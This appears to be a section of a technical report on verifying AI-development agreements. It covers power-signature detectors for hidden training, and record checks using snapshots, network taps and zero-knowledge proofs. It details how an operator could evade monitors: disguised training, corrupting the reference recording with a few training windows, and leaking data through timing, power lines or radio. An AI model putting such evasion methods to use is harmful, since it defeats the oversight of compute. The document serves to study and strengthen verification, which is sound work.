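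The operator can narrow the range by declaring more, provided the verifier can confirm that the declared work ran. Knowing the work's number format, clock speed and overhead would each remove some uncertainty about the energy it used. A record of when each chip was busy would also help, by limiting the time available for hidden work. Baker and colleagues propose comparing the hours that chips were active with the hours that the declared work should have taken if the operator ran it efficiently. Suppose a chip can perform 100 operations an hour in theory and 50 in practice. A declared job of 400 operations should take eight hours, so if the chip was active for ten, the operator must account for the other two.

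An honest operator might have needed all ten hours because its software was less efficient. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such operators improve their software, perhaps with compensation. The operator could also explain the extra hours by letting the verifier repeat some of the work. The verifier would then need access to the operator's model and data, which are much more sensitive than a clock speed or a list of working hours.

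## What if the verifier learns the permitted work instead of the forbidden work?

Most training detectors look for signs of training, so an operator can try to remove those signs. If an agreement requires the operator to declare its work, the verifier can instead record what the declared work looks like and flag anything else. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart described this approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, and Kimpson tested it in November 2026 as the signature check.

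In Scher and Thiergart's version, inspectors get temporary access to the operator's code. They watch the chips run the operator's most common approved jobs, such as serving its main model, and record power draw, network traffic or other measurements. They then fit a detector to those recordings and give up access to the code. After that, they see only new measurements and ask to see the code again only if the measurements depart from the recordings or the operator's work changes.

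### A narrower target

Scher and Thiergart use a hypothetical example, in which training uses 40% of a chip's capacity on average and inference uses 20%, to show how easily an operator might fool a detector that looks for training. The operator could run its training at 20%, which would take twice as long, and a state might accept the delay. A signature check would make the disguise harder, because the training would also have to reproduce the pattern of readings that one particular model produces when it serves users on those chips.

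Another advantage of the signature check is that inspectors record examples at the operator's site, from the system they will be monitoring. A detector that a verifier develops on its own chips may not work there, because the operator may use different software, different kinds of model or even chips of its own design.

Scher and Thiergart expect the recordings to depend little on users' data, so a model should produce similar recordings whether it answers questions about sports or cybersecurity. Inspectors could therefore watch it work on harmless data without seeing sensitive data. Data values can change how much energy a chip uses, but Kimpson's features don't depend on the size of the current, which should reduce the effect.

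### How an isolation forest scores a window

Kimpson's signature check is an *isolation forest*, a collection of 500 decision trees that he fitted only to recordings of declared work. To build each tree, the software takes a sample of the recorded windows, picks a feature at random and splits the windows at a random value of that feature. It keeps splitting each group this way until every window is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. A typical window takes many more splits to isolate than an unusual one because it has many similar neighbours.

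To score a new window, the software passes it down every tree and averages the number of splits, $h$. The score is

$$s = 2^{-h/c},$$

where $c$ is the average number of splits to be expected in a tree of that size, about 10.2 with the usual sample of 256 windows. A window that takes 10.2 splits scores 0.5, and one that takes half as many scores 0.71. Kimpson's threshold was 0.629, or about seven splits.

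The trees contain no splits beyond the range of the declared work, so they can't measure how far outside it a window lies. This may be why hidden training, undisguised training and work unrelated to AI all scored between 0.66 and 0.71. An alarm therefore means only that the chip did something undeclared. The alarm was on 99.8% of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI. The check also flagged every window of a run that ran training steps but discarded every update, so no model learned anything. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but does not establish a violation.

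### What the November 2026 experiment found

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling. He fitted the forest to 680 windows of this work and set the threshold with another 340, half decode and half idle. Together, these two sets of windows make up the *reference*.

He disguised training in five ways: alternating it with inference, running it alongside inference on the same chip, disturbing the timing of its steps in two different ways, and lowering the chip's power limit. The check flagged every window in which training ran alongside inference, and at least 99.9% of the windows for each of the other four disguises.

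He then ran the check continuously on a day of recordings with training hidden inside declared inference. The hidden episodes lasted between 5.1 seconds and four minutes. The check detected all 188 that he scored. For 47 of them, an alarm was already on when the episode began, perhaps left over from the previous episode. Kimpson counted these as detected but excluded them from the median delay, which was 3.0 seconds.

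The check raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for about 95% of that time and spent only 28.5 minutes serving, all of it decode. No alarm occurred during serving, but with so little data the true rate there could be as high as six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would be too many at a large site, since 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day. The verifier would have to combine evidence from many chips before sending anyone to investigate.

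These detection rates are higher than those in the two studies of detectors fitted to examples of training, but Kimpson did not test diluted LoRA, the disguise that both studies found hardest to detect, and his operator did not adapt to the detector. His model also had only 168 million parameters, far fewer than any of Gargiulo and Kulp's models, and ran on one chip, whereas Scher and Thiergart considered clusters.

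An operator might need only small changes to evade this verifier. The disguise that was hardest to distinguish from permitted work ran training alongside inference, held neither job back, and let the chip's own software divide the time between them. Its lowest-scoring window scored 0.658, only 0.029 above the threshold. An operator who could read the forest could adjust this disguise on a similar chip until more of it passed. Nobody has tested how much training the operator would have to give up.

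Much of the signature check's benefit may come from recording the declared work on the monitored chip, rather than from fitting the forest only to permitted work. Kimpson also fitted an ordinary classifier to recordings from the same chip, using declared work and undisguised training but no disguised training. It caught every window of the same hard case, although it flagged 5.3% of decode windows on the test day, against 0.6% for the signature check. The signature check also relies on some knowledge of training, because Kimpson adapted its 25 features from a set that Gargiulo and Kulp had chosen to separate training from inference.

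### Corrupting the reference

The signature check gives a cheating operator a new way to evade detection. The operator can tamper with the reference rather than change its disguise. It trains a model while the inspectors think they are recording inference, and the detector then learns to accept some training as permitted work.

Honest mistakes can also spoil a reference. Kimpson distinguishes a *loud failure*, in which the check raises alarms on declared work, from a *silent failure*, in which it misses hidden training and raises no alarms on declared work. The verifier will notice a loud failure but cannot tell a silent one from the normal results of an honest site.

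| What the reference contains | What happens to hidden training | What happens to declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All declared work in the fit | All 188 episodes detected | One alarm in 8.8 hours | None |
| Only decode | Every window alongside inference flagged | Idle in alarm 99.97% of the time | Loud |
| Only decode in the fit, but decode and idle in the threshold recordings | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms | Silent |
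| 18 windows of training added to the threshold recordings | Hardest case missed completely | Fewer flags than before | Silent |
| 50 windows of training added to the fit | Full fine-tuning missed, LoRA still flagged | No sign of the problem | Silent |

The failure in the third row can happen without cheating, if an inspector forgets to include idling when fitting the forest but includes it when setting the threshold. Idling looks very unlike decode, so it scores high and raises the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786. Hidden training scores below the new threshold and passes. The higher threshold also hides a second mistake, which is that prefill is missing from the fit too. The inspector would notice this at the lower threshold, where the check flags every prefill window, but at the higher one it flags none.

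The fourth row follows from Kimpson's rule, which sets the threshold so that 5% of the recordings used to set it score above it. With 340 windows of declared work, that is 17 windows. Suppose the operator adds 18 windows of training, which score higher than nearly all the declared ones. Now 5% of the 358 windows is 17.9, so the training windows make up the whole 5%. The threshold rises past the declared work to the bottom of the range for undisguised training. The hardest disguise scores just below that range, so the check no longer flags any of it.

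In general, if there are $N$ windows of declared work and the rule leaves a share $\alpha$ above the threshold, the number of training windows needed is about

$$k=\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}N.$$

For $N=340$ and $\alpha=5\%$, this gives 17.9. In Kimpson's test, detection of the hardest case fell to zero at 18 windows, which is 90 seconds of training in a recording of about half an hour. At $\alpha=1\%$, four windows were enough, and at 10% it took 38. A verifier who lowers $\alpha$ to reduce false alarms therefore makes the reference easier to corrupt. Corrupting a longer recording takes more training, but only in proportion to its length.

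Corrupting the fit took more training for some disguises. Fifty training windows, or 7% of the enlarged fit, were enough to hide full fine-tuning from the check. The hardest disguise became fully hidden only when training made up about 60% of the fit, which inspectors should notice much more easily. The threshold recordings are the weaker part of the reference, at least under the one threshold rule Kimpson tested. A rule less sensitive to a few extreme windows might hold up better.

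### Testing with known training

A silent failure produces no alarms, so the verifier has to look for it. The verifier can run the check on known training work and see whether the check flags it. This immediately exposes the inspector's mistake in the third row. In Kimpson's test, the working check flagged all of the undisguised training, while the check fitted without idle flagged 0.17%.

The same test does not expose the 18 added windows, so the verifier would conclude that the check is sound. The corrupted check still flagged at least 99.66% of undisguised training, which is so unlike the declared work that its score stays above the raised threshold. But the check missed all training that used the hardest disguise.

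Kimpson concludes that the known training must resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden training it stands for does. This brings back part of the problem the signature check was supposed to remove. The verifier can build the detector without examples of disguised training, but it still needs them to test it, and it may not think of the disguise the operator uses.

### Detectors fitted elsewhere

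A verifier could avoid recording at the operator's site by using a detector that someone else has published. Kimpson tried this with Gargiulo and Kulp's unhardened and hardened forests. He refitted both from their published recordings, using his own features, and applied them to his recordings. His versions were somewhat weaker than the originals, reaching 91% accuracy on Gargiulo and Kulp's data, compared with the 97% they report.

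| Work on Kimpson's chip | Flagged by the unhardened forest | Flagged by the hardened forest |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 100% | 100% |
| Declared decode | 0% | 0% |
| Declared prefill | 2.4% | 100% |
| Training alongside inference, neither held back | 0% | 100% |
| Training alongside inference, one held back | 100% | 100% |

The hardened forest caught all the hidden training, but it also classified every window of declared prefill as training. An honest company would therefore be accused whenever its chips processed a long prompt. The unhardened forest mostly accepted prefill but completely missed the hardest disguise. The verifier could not have predicted from either forest which of these errors to expect.

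The error on prefill is surprising, because all of Gargiulo and Kulp's inference recordings were of prefill-style work. Hardening may have caused it. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises mix training with inference, and hardening labels those mixtures as training, which could lead the forest to flag some prefill-like patterns as training too. Kimpson's much smaller model and different recording equipment could also have contributed.

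The average flag rate across workloads would have hidden this problem. Kimpson required a transferred forest to flag at most 20% of declared work, and the hardened forest passed at 16.7% only because he had five times as many decode windows as prefill windows. A verifier should therefore set a separate limit for each declared workload. If the detector is published, an honest operator can at least run this test and object before the detector is used.

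*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a study from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, also fits a detector to one class of work, in this case training. The detector was fitted to power readings from a chip training language models of the Llama family. Training runs of another family, Qwen, scored close to the Llama runs. Inference and the training of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, scored much further away. Training of BERT, an older kind of language model, fell near the detector's boundary.

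Those results suggest that the pattern of training carries over from one family of language models to another, at least on a single chip. But the operator again has the easier task against such a detector, because training goes undetected once it looks different enough from the examples. BERT training nearly did, though nobody tried to disguise it. The method seems better suited to checking a declared training run, because an operator who wants to show that the chip is doing that run has no reason to make it look different from the examples.

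### Which parts could be public

The verifier would gain little by hiding the fitted forest from the operator, because the operator could record the same jobs on a similar chip and build a close copy. The verifier might as well share the features, the forest and the threshold, so that the operator can confirm that the check accepts its declared work.

The operator has more reason than the verifier to keep the forest secret from outsiders, because recordings of the operator's serving software might reveal something about its model. The two parties could publish the method (the features, the type of forest and the rule for setting the threshold) and keep the fitted forest private. Researchers could then look for flaws in the method using their own chips and jobs, as Kimpson did.

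The secret sampling draws that *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload* proposes could also protect the reference. Suppose the inspectors record ten sessions and only afterwards draw two at random to set the threshold. An operator who trained during one session would have a one-in-five chance of affecting the threshold. The inspectors could also compare the thresholds each session would give and question any outliers. An operator who trained during all ten would defeat both measures, but would have to deceive the inspectors ten times.

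The verifier has to record several sessions anyway. When Kimpson built small references, each from a single day, they flagged 29% of decode windows from other days, even though the model and chip were the same. The full reference, which covered several days, flagged only 5 of 850 decode windows, each the first window of its run.

### Who should witness the recording?

Kimpson compares the reference to the template in warhead verification. Inspectors can compare other warheads with one they know is genuine, but the hard part is establishing that the first one is genuine. Here, inspectors have to establish that the chip was doing only the declared work.

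Reading the operator's code is not enough, because the chip may also be running other code. In the hardest disguise, training used capacity that the inference job left spare, so an inspector who watched only the inference job would have seen nothing wrong. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that inspectors may struggle to be sure they are seeing the true code. The probe can't confirm this either. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* treats confirming that declared work ran as a separate problem, which requires methods such as repeating the computation.

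The witnesses would also learn a lot about the operator's model. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a neutral party, or inspectors who live at the site and have little contact with their home country. If AI development is moving quickly, these restrictions might last only months or a couple of years, until the secrets are out of date. A domestic regulator could probably rely on ordinary confidentiality rules. Between rivals, each inspection would need witnesses whom both sides trust, and they could not all be the operator's own staff.

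Baker and colleagues suggest making the recording on hardware that the verifier controls, so that the operator could not run a second job unnoticed while it was being made. However, the signature would have to carry over from the verifier's chips to the operator's, and Kimpson's single-day references did not carry over reliably even between days on one chip. Baker and colleagues list predicting a workload's physical signature as an open research problem.

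The verifier could also check the recording afterwards. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way for an operator to prove that a cluster ran no undeclared work, using evidence that the operator can't tamper with. Even if this method is too expensive or intrusive to use all year, the parties might accept it for the few hours spent recording the reference. Nobody has tried using it to check a reference recording.

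### When the permitted work changes

A company's signature may change when it starts serving a new model or rewrites its serving software. The check should then raise alarms, and the inspectors have to return, read the code and record the new work. Kimpson's check flagged all prefill when he left it out of the reference, even though the reference already included decode on the same model and chip. One forest could accept decode, prefill and idling together, so the verifier can use the same detector for several jobs if it has a recording of each.

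Nobody knows how many recordings a real site would need. Scher and Thiergart expect most chips to run a fairly small number of popular models, but they don't know whether serving the same model on 16 chips and on 128 would count as one signature or two. A cloud provider whose customers run thousands of different programs could hardly declare and record them all. The signature check best suits a site that does a few stable jobs, such as a data centre that has agreed only to serve approved models.

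A longer list of permitted work might also weaken the check. Each new recording adds to the range of patterns the forest accepts, and hidden training needs to resemble only one of them. Kimpson did not test how detection changes as the list grows.

Training could also go undetected between a software change and the next inspection. If the new work keeps the alarm on, hidden training can't set off another one. In Kimpson's test with a decode-only reference, 164 of the 188 hidden episodes began while an alarm was already sounding. An operator could create this situation deliberately by introducing harmless new software and then training until the inspectors arrived. The agreement would have to require operators to declare changes in advance and keep running the old version until the inspectors have recorded the new one. For a company that updates its software every week, that could be a heavier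 burden than the monitoring.

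## Can the check be public while the operator's records stay confidential?

A signature check compares physical patterns, so inspectors must return whenever new software changes those patterns. A verifier can avoid this by checking records of the computation. The operator records what it ran, and the verifier repeats a few randomly chosen parts to see whether they give the recorded results. This method can be completely public, because disguising how the work looks from outside won't change the result of repeating it. But the records contain the operator's model and data, so the verifier needs a way to check them without reading them.

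### Snapshots and transcripts

Shavit's 2023 scheme compares snapshots of the weights on each chip with the operator's training transcript. It builds on earlier methods for proving who had trained a model. When many chips train a large model together, each chip's snapshot contains only the piece of the model's weights held on that chip. The chips take snapshots at random times because an operator who knew the times in advance could load false weights just before each snapshot. Refusing to supply a transcript that matched a snapshot would itself be a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

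Smaller training runs take more inspections to catch. Suppose each chip saves a snapshot about once every ten days, and the verifier wants a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days. For an operator with 100,000 chips, Shavit calculates that the verifier would need to inspect about 770 chips a year to catch runs of about $10^{25}$ operations. Catching runs the size of GPT-3, a 2020 model that took about $3\times10^{23}$ operations, would take about 24,000 inspections a year.

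### A four-step example

Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and each training step moves the weight halfway towards the next number in the data. The operator declares that the data were 4, 8, 2 and 6, but it secretly used a forbidden number, 12, instead of 8 in step 2.

| Step | Declared data | Weight if the declaration were true | Actual weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 0 |
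| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.75 | 5.25 |

Before any check, the operator gives the verifier a fingerprint of every weight and every piece of data in its record. This *commitment* binds the operator to its record, just as sealing binds a verifier to its detector. The verifier then picks a step at random, and the operator supplies the weights and data recorded for that step so that it can be repeated.

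If the operator recorded the actual weights, step 2 fails, because halfway from 2 to 8 is 5, not 7. The other three steps pass, so one random check has a 25% chance of exposing the lie. If the operator recorded the weights that the declared data would have produced, every step passes. But a snapshot taken after step 2 would contain 7, 4.5 or 5.25, none of which appears in the record. The verifier therefore needs both the repeated steps and the snapshots.

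In a real run, the operator saves all the weights at intervals, and each check repeats only the stretch of training between two consecutive saved copies. If 1% of the stretches are false, 300 random checks will find at least one about 95% of the time. But an operator that inserted weights it had secretly trained elsewhere might need only one false stretch. In a record of 10,000 stretches, 300 random checks would find it only 3% of the time. The verifier could improve its chances by also repeating the stretches in which the weights changed most.

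Researchers have shown that some earlier proofs of training can be forged. Shavit's problem is harder, because the operator knows the true history of the run and may be willing to spend more on a false history than the original training cost. To make forgery harder, Shavit suggests that the operator commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it can't yet know what weights a snapshot will contain. This doesn't extend easily to reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own attempts at tasks, and those data don't exist before training.

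The verifier can also keep some of its tests secret. The operator has to commit to its record before learning which tests the verifier will use, so it can't adjust the record to pass them. Shavit compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which does not disclose all its methods for detecting nuclear activity. A public check can therefore include secret tests without its main result depending on secrecy.

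### Why honest chips disagree

Two chips can do the same calculation correctly and get slightly different answers. Chips round after each addition, so the result depends on the order in which they add. For example, a chip that keeps three significant digits would add 1,000 and 4 to get 1,000, then add another 4 and still have 1,000. If it added the two 4s first, it would round 1,008 to 1,010. Different chips and programs add in different orders, and the small differences grow over many training steps.

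In Shavit's scheme, the verifier accepts a stretch of training if repeating it produces weights close enough to the recorded ones. But a larger tolerance gives a dishonest operator more room to alter the result.

Exact repetition would remove that room. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya argues that the operator can make exact repetition possible by recording what determines the order of addition: the chip model, the software versions, how the model was split across chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Another kind of computer could then imitate the original chip's rounding. Cankaya demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion parameters, but the software is not yet optimised for speed.

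### Taps and an isolated facility

In Shavit's proposal, the verifier and operator would repeat the work on a small cluster of chips that both trust. Cankaya's design is for rival states that don't trust any of each other's chips, and it can be fitted to existing data centres.

The operator's chips sit inside a boundary, and a device called a *network tap* copies the traffic on each cable that crosses it. The tap computes fingerprints of the traffic and sends only those to the verifier. It can't be reprogrammed, and it doesn't interpret what it copies. The optical fibre carrying the fingerprints splits in two, so the operator receives the same signal and can confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The operator's equipment retransmits the signal to remove any message hidden in the timing or the light. The verifier's device also gets a copy of the retransmitted signal, so it can detect any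 change.

The operator keeps the full traffic and a list of the jobs it came from. Later, the verifier picks some fingerprints at random, and the operator brings the matching data to an isolated facility inside its own data centre. The facility contains at least three small computer clusters: one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster repeats the work and checks it against the rules. A result leaves the facility only if all the clusters reach the same one.

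| Material | What the operator sees | What the verifier sees |
|---|---|---|
| Model, users' data and network traffic | Everything | Nothing outside the facility |
| Fingerprints | All of them, and it can recompute them | All of them |
| Choice of records to check | Nothing until the verifier announces it | Everything, because it makes the choice |
| Result of a check | The same result as the verifier | Which fingerprints passed, or which ones point to a violation |

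The verifier's own computers handle the operator's secrets inside the facility, so confidentiality depends on what information can leave. A verifier could program its cluster to disagree deliberately, which would leak one bit each time. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree on how many such faults to tolerate.

The design is better suited to inference than to training. An inference job can run within a group of a few hundred chips, with only text and other modest traffic crossing the boundary. For training, the boundary might have to surround the whole cluster, or the taps would have to copy traffic from much faster links, probably by sampling it. Cankaya invites security specialists to find errors in the design, and the tap arrangement still needs engineering tests.

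Repeating a computation confirms what ran. The verifier must then decide whether it was allowed. Counting operations is straightforward, but deciding whether users were planning a cyberattack takes judgement. Cankaya suggests that AI inspectors could make that judgement inside the facility. An operator could try to fool such an inspector, so this also raises the question of whether to publish the detector.

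### Proofs without a shared facility

A zero-knowledge proof would let the operator show that a computation was correct without putting its data on the verifier's computers. The operator turns the computation into a large set of equations, commits to all the values in them, and proves that the values satisfy the equations without revealing the values.

The proof can be much shorter than the computation because random checks can replace full repetition. For example, suppose the operator claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, $A$ and $B$, gives a third, $C$. Instead of repeating the multiplication, one can choose a random list of numbers $r$ and test whether

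$$A(Br)=Cr.$$

If $C$ is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. The check takes about $n^2$ steps instead of $n^3$ for tables with $n$ rows and columns.

The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one step of LoRA training takes two to four minutes on a data-centre chip for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. This is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving is slow because the operator has to account for every intermediate value, and because the proof systems use much larger whole numbers than the short number formats that AI chips handle quickly.

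Even proofs that take a lot of computation can be useful when applied to a random sample of requests. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day with a 13-billion-parameter model. With 100 chips set aside, the operator could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. Within that limit, nearly 5 million requests a day could still be forbidden ones.

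Another way to save effort is to prove less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a "proof of training" that shows a committed model achieves a claimed score on a set of test texts. According to Xia and colleagues, the computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on how many steps the training took. But because the proof covers only the model's score, it can't show whether the operator stayed within a limit on training compute.

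### A proposal for frontier training

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to check the largest training runs. The checking program would be public and the same for every model. The description of the operator's model would stay private, although the verifier could infer the number of layers and the approximate size.

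The operator would commit to the model's design, data and starting weights before training. At every step, its chips would compute fingerprints of six intermediate results in each layer, while taps recorded fingerprints of the traffic between machines. When the verifier chose a step to check, the operator would rerun it and prove that randomly chosen numbers in it matched both sets of fingerprints.

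The proof would cover the chips' actual rounded arithmetic. Most earlier systems convert the model to whole numbers and so prove a slightly different computation. But rounding rules out the test with $r$, because the two sides would round differently even when $C$ is correct. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead check 4,605 random entries of each large multiplication. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the check will almost certainly find one. If only 0.01% are wrong, the chance of finding one is about 37%.

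They estimate that the scheme would add about 2–10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run. Most of this comes from making the chips repeat their work exactly, for which they use a range of 1.6–8.2%, based on a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips. The total is therefore an extrapolation, and it assumes faster fingerprinting software than they have now. It also leaves out the extra costs of splitting individual layers across chips, which operators often do with large models.

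The 2–10% does not include producing the proofs. By their figures, fully proving one training step takes about $2.6\times10^{13}$ elementary checks. Together, 1,024 chips could do a billion checks a second, so one step would occupy them for about seven hours. Ten such proofs would use about 0.7% of the chip-hours in a 405-billion-parameter run. Full proofs are therefore practical only if the verifier fully checks very few steps and relies on smaller checks for the rest.

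Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, or around the middle of 2029. They say this depends on coordinated progress on thirteen open problems, three of which are critical:

- **Exact repetition.** The part of training that computes adjustments to the model's attention layers currently takes 23–82% longer when the chips have to repeat it exactly. The target is under 5%.
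- **Matching traffic to the computation.** The software that moves data between chips doesn't arrange it in a fixed, documented way, so a verifier can't yet reliably match the tapped traffic to the operator's records.
- **Proving the backward pass.** Nobody has proved a complete training step of a language model in the chips' own arithmetic. The target is a model with just a million parameters, and failure would mean redesigning the scheme.

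The title's claim that verification "is possible" is therefore premature. The paper makes a detailed case that earlier cost estimates were too high, but its riskiest component hasn't worked even on a tiny model. The scheme also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or using only some of a model's parameters for each piece of text, and many leading models involve at least one of these.

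The paper is a preprint, so independent experts may not have checked it. Its authors did the security analysis themselves, and a government would want outside cryptographers to look for flaws in it before relying on the 36-month estimate.

### What the records leave out

Even a perfect proof covers only recorded work. An operator could prove that a declared run stayed within the limit while doing another on chips the verifier doesn't know about. Shavit proposes that governments track every new data-centre chip from the factory, which is feasible because fewer than two dozen factories could make such chips in 2023. But companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features his scheme needs. Some chips would also have to be exempt, because there is no simple way to tell AI training from other scientific computing.

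Undeclared work could also run on spare capacity in monitored chips. The verifier would therefore still need compute accounting, which could cover memory as well as operations. To use the results of undeclared work, the operator has to get them out. Network taps can catch this if repeating the declared work reproduces all the outgoing traffic exactly. Any unexplained variation could carry hidden data, and so could radio signals or fluctuations on a power line. Cankaya thinks holding such leaks below a few thousand bits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At 1,000 bits per second, a 3-gigabyte model would take about nine months to send. A leak of the same size from the isolated facility to the verifier would be far more serious, because a few bits could reveal a valuable secret.

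Hardware faults would make an honest operator fail some checks, so a dishonest one could blame hardware for its own changes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that chips would silently make 100 to 1,000 errors during the training of a 405-billion-parameter model. The parties would need to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch.

### How small the gaps would have to be

These gaps matter most for reinforcement learning. Much of it is a model attempting tasks, which is ordinary inference and needs little communication. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer considers an operator that has hidden 5% of its chips and could use them to update the model while the monitored 95% generate the attempts. He thinks training could continue at close to its previous efficiency under the checks that existed when he wrote.

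In his judgement, any one of three measures would substantially slow training with current methods:

| Measure | Clymer's threshold | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting for the chips' computing or memory | More than 95% of computation explained | The rest would add little to what the operator could already do on hidden chips |
| Erasing the chips' memory | Every few minutes | At 100 kilobytes a second, loading even a 3-gigabyte model takes about eight hours |
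| Repeating a sample of outputs | Less than 0.01% of the traffic able to carry hidden data | The operator would have to discard nearly all the attempts it generated |

Existing prototypes for repeating outputs left about 1% of the traffic unexplained, a hundred times Cankaya's threshold. The memory threshold looks even harder to meet. Cankaya estimates that verifiably filling the working memory of a group of chips would take tens of minutes, and filling their storage drives would take hours.

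Clymer reached these figures after about a week's work, so they are rough. He originally called it an open question whether any of the measures was feasible at short notice, but in a later edit he was more hopeful, especially about memory accounting and repeating outputs. He expects the thresholds to hold for only a limited time, because developers could find training methods that need less communication. He guesses that finding them would take at least a year, or less if AI systems were doing much of the research.

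### Combining records with sensors

Checking records demands more of the operator than physical sensing does. A current probe requires access to the chip's power cables, but the operator can run any software and doesn't have to save anything. For a record check, the operator has to make its work repeatable and store a lot of data. In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' scheme, the weights from just the last 100 steps would take up 81 terabytes. Cankaya's design also needs taps, guards and an isolated facility at each data centre.

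In return, the operator gets a check that is much easier to trust. A probe can reveal part of a model's design, and its detector can mistake honest work for training. Repeating a computation gives a result that both sides can reproduce, and the operator can read the whole method without learning which records the verifier will choose. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for a shared facility, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' version would still need taps or trusted network hardware to show that the recorded training took place.

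The two methods also make up for each other's weaknesses. A probe detects all activity on its chip, including undeclared work, but can only suggest what that work was, whereas a record check can establish exactly what the declared work was but may miss undeclared work. If a probe flagged ten minutes of apparent training while the operator's records showed only inference, the verifier could have the recorded work for those ten minutes repeated. An honest operator could then clear itself without showing anyone its model. If the records were correct but didn't explain the current the probe measured, the verifier would have good reason to look for a second job on the same chips.

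Cankaya recommends filters on the power lines to stop hidden messages from leaving through the power supply. The filters could also remove some of the fast fluctuations that a probe measures, so the verifier would have to install the probe between the filters and the chips.
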